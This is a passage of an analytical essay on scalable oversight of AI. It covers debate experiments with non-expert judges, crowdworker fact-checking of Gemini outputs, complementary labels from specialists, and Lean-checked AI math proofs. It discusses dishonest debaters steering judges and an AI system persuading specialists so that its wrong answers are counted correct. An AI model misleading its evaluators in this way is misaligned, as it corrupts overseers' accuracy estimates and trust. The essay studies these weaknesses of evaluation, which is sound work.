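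But if that step requires legal training and she would judge it correctly only 60% of the time, narrowing the dispute to it leaves her accuracy at 60%. A dishonest debater can also influence where the dispute goes by challenging a correct step that sounds odd to outsiders. The reply works for "Does the statute require a signature?", which the cardiologist can answer by reading one sentence, but it is much less convincing for "Would a court treat this email as signed?"

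Mathematical work on debate doesn't settle this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes protocols with formal guarantees that need only a few human judgments to catch a wrong claim, but someone still has to be able to make those judgments. Developers could send them to a specialist, or ask specialists only which answers their own field rules out.

The main debate experiments have not tested the reply properly either. Khan and colleagues' judges read whole debates, whereas the original proposal has judges rule on a single piece. Some judges could ask questions after each round and so steer the debate towards whatever puzzled them most, but they were exactly as accurate as judges who only read a finished transcript. This is weak evidence against the idea that outsiders can find the decisive point for themselves, although the debaters might still find it for them.

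Michael and colleagues worry that some questions may lead to arguments too complex for the judge to follow. They hope that she would then stay unsure rather than become confident in the wrong answer. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier work on four games that simulate oversight found that debate succeeded more often than the alternatives for a given gap in strength, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

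### Showing the evidence without the verdict

An experiment that resembles ordinary rating work supports the reply better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers with web access to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers had selected the crowdworkers for general competence rather than knowledge of any subject.

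An AI fact-checker doing the same task judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of crowdworkers was right 71.3%. Using the crowdworkers' ratings for these 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, better than either alone.

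Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of AI assistance, each with a separate group of raters. Some raters saw only the AI's web searches, and others also saw passages it had selected as evidence. Other versions added the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. On the 280 difficult sentences, only the version that showed just the searches and selected passages reliably improved overall accuracy.

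Raters relied too heavily on the AI's reasoning and verdict, which canceled out the benefit of seeing them. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, the selected passages alone raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised it to 86%. On sentences the AI had judged incorrectly, accuracy was 61.5% without help and 64.0% with the passages, a difference that could be chance. Adding the reasoning and verdict on these sentences made raters reliably less accurate than unaided raters.

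The AI's confidence was at most 62% for all of these sentences, which the display counted as low. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw it with this score still did reliably worse than unaided raters (p = 0.042). Raters who saw only the verdict did not do reliably worse, but the difference between the two results may be noise.

One version resembled a short debate, with one AI report arguing the sentence was accurate and another arguing it was inaccurate. This version neither helped raters when the AI's own verdict was right nor hurt them when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect many raters ignored the reports, which contained twice as much text as any other version. They also hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

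In a later round with the same pool of raters, the selected passages no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence lowered overall accuracy (p = 0.004). Unaided accuracy on the full set had by then risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, probably because of practice, so help that suits a novice can apparently hold back a more skilled rater.

These results show that people who were not selected for expertise can settle some factual questions once someone finds the right passage for them. But the analysis did not separate sentences that needed specialist knowledge from sentences that anyone could check, so an average over both can't show how well the crowdworkers did on claims like the one about contracts.

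### Does debate weaken the effect of tone?

None of the experiments with stories, COVID-19 claims and Gemini's sentences changed an argument's tone alone, so they can't measure a cue effect. They do suggest where tone could still influence judges.

Debate could weaken the effect of confidence on judges by giving both answers an equally confident advocate. Khan and colleagues' human judges saw debates between two copies of the same model with nearly identical instructions, so the two sides probably sounded about equally certain. That would change if an honest debater admitted that the evidence was weak and its opponent didn't. A judge who knew the field might respect the admission, but an outsider has less knowledge to weigh against the opponent's certainty.

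A consultancy has no such balance, and it can make people surer of their mistakes. In the COVID-19 study, judges with mainstream views who were wrong before and after a consultancy became 20 points more confident on average, compared with 10 points after a debate. Judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy in both formats. The Brier score measures how far stated confidence is from the truth. Lower is better, and always answering "50% sure" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancies and 0.231 after debates.

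Allowing free argument seems to give persuasive wording a chance to sway judges. Khan and colleagues tested debates in which the debaters could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. Language models acting as judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The human raters in Jain and colleagues' study likewise did well when shown selected passages, but over-relied on the AI when they also saw its reasoning and verdict. Neither result isolates the effect of tone, because reasoning adds content as well as confident wording. But both suggest giving outsiders more evidence and less argument, at least when they can understand the evidence.

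Michael and colleagues read every debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong judgment and labeled what had gone wrong. They thought rhetoric and style had persuaded the judge in two of the mistaken debates and two of the mistaken consultancies, 8% of each. That is probably an undercount, since a judge can respond to a confident tone without mentioning it, and a researcher reading the transcript may not notice.

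Rahman and colleagues had language models classify the persuasion strategies. Presenting conflicting evidence was the most common, appearing in about two-thirds of the debates, and emotional appeals were rare. This is reassuring about the kind of argument debaters used, but it is little evidence of how assertive they were, because a debater can present conflicting evidence cautiously or with complete certainty.

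### What a study should record

Future studies could answer more of these questions with little extra work. Most importantly, they could record each judge's field and whether each question belongs to it. Rahman and colleagues grouped their judges by beliefs about COVID-19, which suited their purpose but doesn't show whether a nurse judged the claims differently from an accountant. A short knowledge test would help too. If judges in the field also answered every question with the same help, comparing their results with the outsiders' would show how much of the outsiders' error comes from missing expertise and how much from a bad debate.

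Studies should also report what judges could open and check. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether judges made mistakes because they lacked a document or because they lacked expertise in the field. They should include how often the AI argued for the right answer, because that determines how much accuracy a judge loses by simply trusting the AI.

Most of the debate experiments already record judges' confidence. When Khan and colleagues excluded judgments made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained in one version of the debates, and judges were right on 94% of them. These judges could tell fairly well when they had understood a story they hadn't read. Recording confidence before and after the debate would show whether people who lack expertise in a field can do the same, or whether a debate makes them feel better informed than they are.

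Studies of evaluator expertise need to report abstentions separately from wrong answers. Jain and colleagues let raters choose "Can't confidently assess" but asked them to avoid it, and counted it as a wrong answer. That makes sense for measuring how many correct labels a system produces, but it doesn't distinguish a rater who recognizes the limits of her knowledge from one who believes a falsehood.

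Finally, researchers need to measure tone. People who don't know the right answer could rate how assertive each argument sounds, as Hosking and colleagues' third group of crowdworkers did. Better still, researchers could rewrite the debates so that the honest side hedges for some judges and the dishonest side hedges for others, while keeping the quotations and claims the same. If lawyers and cardiologists then judged debates about contracts and about heart failure, researchers could see whether an opposing debater protects judges from being swayed by a confident tone when their own knowledge can't.

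## Splitting one judgment among several specialists

Yin and colleagues propose asking each specialist only about her own part of a question, whereas a debate has one outsider decide the whole question. Suppose an AI system has to choose the cause of a patient's breathlessness from four options: a heart disease, a lung disease, a blood disease and a kidney disease. To find out how often the system is right, a developer picks one of the four matching specialists at random for each case. A developer who picks the cardiologist asks her only whether the answer is the heart disease.

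If the cardiologist says yes, the developer has the right answer, which Yin and colleagues call an ordinary label. If she says no, the developer has a complementary label, which rules out one option without identifying the right one. She needs to know what heart disease looks like, but she doesn't have to choose between lung, blood and kidney disease. This design is attractive if expertise protects people only inside their own field, because no specialist has to judge anything outside theirs.

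### Estimating accuracy from wrong options

A complementary label can show that the system was wrong, but not that it was right. If the system chose the heart disease and the cardiologist rules it out, the system made a mistake. If it chose the lung disease, ruling out the heart disease still leaves three possible answers, and the lung disease may not be the right one.

Yin and colleagues correct for the errors that these labels miss. Let K be the number of options, A the system's accuracy, and q the share of complementary labels on which the system avoided the ruled-out option. When the system is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options. The random draw makes each of these equally likely to be the ruled-out one, so the system avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Therefore

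q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 0.9, accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.70. The system chose the ruled-out option 10% of the time. On average, only one error in three is a choice of the ruled-out option, so the system was wrong 30% of the time.

The formula depends on the random draw. If specialists could choose which option to rule out, they might pick the silliest one, which the system would have avoided anyway. If they always did this, q would be 100%, and so would the estimated accuracy.

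### How many judgments does it take?

Complementary labels carry less information than ordinary ones, so a developer needs more of them. According to Yin and colleagues, matching the precision of one ordinary label takes

1 + (K − 2)/A

complementary labels. In the example, this is 1 + 2/0.7, or about 3.9. With ten options and the same accuracy, it would be about 12.4.

The draw also produces some ordinary labels, because a quarter of the time it picks the specialist in charge of the right option. From 1,000 questions, the developer would get about 250 ordinary and 750 complementary labels. Weighted by their precision, these are worth about 444 ordinary labels.

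A simpler method would do equally well here. The developer could ask the specialists in turn about each question, stopping when one confirms her option or only one option is left. This takes 2.25 judgments per question on average, so 1,000 judgments would reveal the right answer to about 444 questions. Asking one specialist per question is more efficient when the system is more accurate and less efficient when it is less accurate. At 90% accuracy, the 1,000 judgments would be equivalent to about 483 ordinary labels. The developer also doesn't have to pass questions between specialists. But if every option has a reliable specialist, the specialists can already find the right answer together, even when none of them could find it alone.

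### Experiments without specialists

Yin and colleagues tested the method on two tasks that resemble divided expert work. In the first, a language model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, each of which could have its own analyst. In the second, it sorted abstracts of medical papers by type of disease. The researchers simulated the analysts and doctors by generating all the labels from the benchmarks' answers, so these specialists never made a mistake.

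The table shows the model's estimated accuracy with the typical error of a single estimate (one standard deviation). The last column combines the estimates from both kinds of label, giving more weight to the more precise one.

| Task | Ordinary labels | Complementary labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, 496 reports | 19.4% ± 7.1 | 10.8% ± 16.5 | 18.0% ± 6.5 |
| Finance, 3,269 reports | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 22.6% ± 2.6 |
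| Medical abstracts | 70.4% ± 1.0 | 68.8% ± 1.1 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |

Complementary labels were most useful in medicine, where adding them reduced the typical error by about a quarter. They helped little in finance, even though there were 15 of them for every ordinary label. With 16 options and an accuracy of about 22%, matching one ordinary label takes about 65 complementary labels.

In a further experiment, Yin and colleagues used complementary labels to improve AI systems without retraining a language model. They used two programs, ADAS and AFlow, to search for better workflows, which are the series of steps a model follows to reach its answer. They scored each candidate workflow using complementary labels. The best workflow that ADAS found for medical abstracts first listed the medical principles in the text, then passed them to a separate step that chose the disease category.

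The workflows that the two programs found did better than human-designed ones on GPQA, mathematics problems and medical abstracts. This shows that complementary labels can guide a search, but the labels again came from benchmark answers.

Yin and colleagues also scored workflows in two ways, by the raw share q and by the accuracy calculated from it, and reported whichever performed better, which somewhat favors their method. On medical abstracts, ADAS reached 67.8% with the calculated accuracy and 61.6% with the raw share. Yin and colleagues attribute such differences to the extra noise from the conversion. But a workflow with a higher q always has a higher calculated accuracy, so both scores rank workflows identically on the same labels. The difference must come from chance or from how the search program uses the size of a score.

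### When a specialist rejects the right answer

Real specialists make mistakes in their own fields, like the radiologists who accepted about half of the wrong advice they saw. Suppose that specialists reject the right option 20% of the time but never confirm a wrong one, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. The system is still right 70% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, 250 go to the specialist in charge of the right option, and she rules it out in 50 of them.

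| | Complementary labels | System avoided the ruled-out option |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist ruled out a wrong option | 750 | 675 (90%) |
| Specialist ruled out the right option | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Total | 800 | 690 (86.25%) |

In the second row, the system avoids the ruled-out option only when its own answer is wrong. The estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.8625 − 2 = 0.5875, or about 59% instead of 70%. The estimate is this far off even though only one complementary label in 16 is false, because the formula multiplies any error in q by three.

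False complementary labels lower the accuracy estimate more for better systems. If s is the share of these labels that are false, the estimate falls by s(KA − 1). With the same specialists, a perfect system would appear to be 81% accurate, while the estimate for one that guessed at random would still be right on average. A 10-point difference between two systems would shrink to 7.5 points, but the better system would still score higher. The labels could therefore be good enough for choosing between systems even when they give the wrong accuracy for both.

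A developer could notice this problem without knowing any of the answers. With four options, specialists should confirm their option 25% of the time, because that is how often the draw picks the right one. Here they would confirm it only 20% of the time, and with 1,000 questions chance rarely moves this figure by more than 3 points. The check can fail if specialists also confirm some wrong options. If they confirmed one in 15 of them, the rate would be back at 25%.

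The results also depend on whether specialists and the system fail on the same questions. Suppose the system is wrong on every question where the specialist would reject the right option. It then avoids the right option in all 50 false rejections, and the estimate rises to 72%. The ordinary labels would be more misleading, because they would come only from questions on which the specialist recognized the right answer, and the system is right on 87.5% of those.

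### When the system persuades the specialist

In the procedure that Yin and colleagues describe, the specialist answers a question about the case and doesn't need to see what the system chose or why, so a confident tone can't sway her. But a developer might show her the system's argument, for example because the case is too hard to judge without help.

In the example, the system gets 300 questions wrong, and the draw sends 75 of them to the specialist in charge of the option the system chose. Complementary labels catch only these 75 errors. If the specialist accepts the system's argument and confirms the wrong option on 30 of them, the developer has 720 complementary labels left, and the system avoids the ruled-out option in 675 of those (93.75%). The estimated accuracy then rises from 70% to 81%. If the specialist confirms the wrong option on all 75, the estimate rises to 100%.

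The 30 wrong confirmations also end up among the ordinary labels, where they count as correct answers by the system. A program searching for better workflows could then favor those that argue well for wrong options. Unlike wrong rejections, which make a system look worse than it is, persuasion gives it credit for misleading people. The safest remedy is to collect the specialists' judgments before they see the system's answer.

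### Errors between fields

Many AI answers have no fixed list of options to rule out. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended questions can be turned into multiple-choice ones. When a large software service fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each part can say whether the fault lies in theirs. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that complementary labels may make no sense for problems that are hard to divide this way.

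Even the software example assumes that the fault belongs to one part. Suppose one component sends distances in miles and another reads them as kilometers. Each component may do what its own engineers intended, so both teams could honestly rule theirs out. The fault would be in the connection between them, which was not among the options.

An answer that combines several fields can be wrong even when specialists have correctly confirmed each part. Suppose an AI system tells a hospital that it doesn't have to report a small drop in one patient's heart function to the company sponsoring a drug trial. A cardiologist confirms that the drop needs no treatment, and a lawyer confirms that the contract requires the hospital to report only changes that could affect other patients in the trial. Both statements are true, but the conclusion is false if a small drop can be an early sign that the drug damages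 the heart. Both specialists can miss the error because the lawyer doesn't know what the drop could mean and the cardiologist, who would know, hasn't read the contract.

Adding a third specialist who works alone would not help. The cardiologist and the lawyer would have to talk to each other, or someone who knows enough about both fields would have to check how their statements fit together. This can take a lot of work, since a five-part answer has ten pairs of parts that might conflict.

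Fields can also overlap. A cardiologist and a kidney specialist might both claim a case of heart failure caused by kidney disease, but the method allows only one correct option. Yin and colleagues list overlapping fields, biased experts and uncertain answers as problems for future versions, and point to existing research on noisy and biased complementary labels.

### Proofs that a computer can check

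In mathematics, a computer can do part of the specialists' work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, which form 372 families of related results in fields from number theory to mathematical physics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it also published versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

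Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules, so a confident tone doesn't affect the check. For the other 58% of the main results, readers still depend on specialists. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean version.

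OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Because this error was also in a link, a specialist who checked one of the dependent manuscripts but took the construction for granted could have found every other step correct and still approved a faulty proof.

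Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found it, while Infobae credits outside experts. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

Specialists can check only a small part of such a release quickly. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialty in number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered only seven relevant and found one that Lean had verified. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them. Their poor writing is a reason not to spend time on them, but it doesn't show that the proofs are wrong.

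### What the computer does not check

Lean checks the code, and the code may not match the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), for example, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a faulty proof. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for a Lean version, the chatbot used the correct factorization instead. Lean accepted this version, which confirmed the statement, but the written proof was still wrong.

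Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one step, the paper claims a bound that uses four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. The Lean result is weaker, so it doesn't confirm the paper's claim. The main theorem could still be true. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who wants to use a step from the paper still needs someone to check that step.

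Specialists also have to judge whether a verified theorem is the one a company announced. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have proved that pure Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, which counts under the official description of the prize problem only if the proof also establishes further properties. Lean can't settle this dispute, which is about what the problem requires.

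Lean also cannot check whether an idea is new. In August, OpenAI released ten results, each with a Lean certificate, according to its paper *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts who read the long paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent research without properly citing it.
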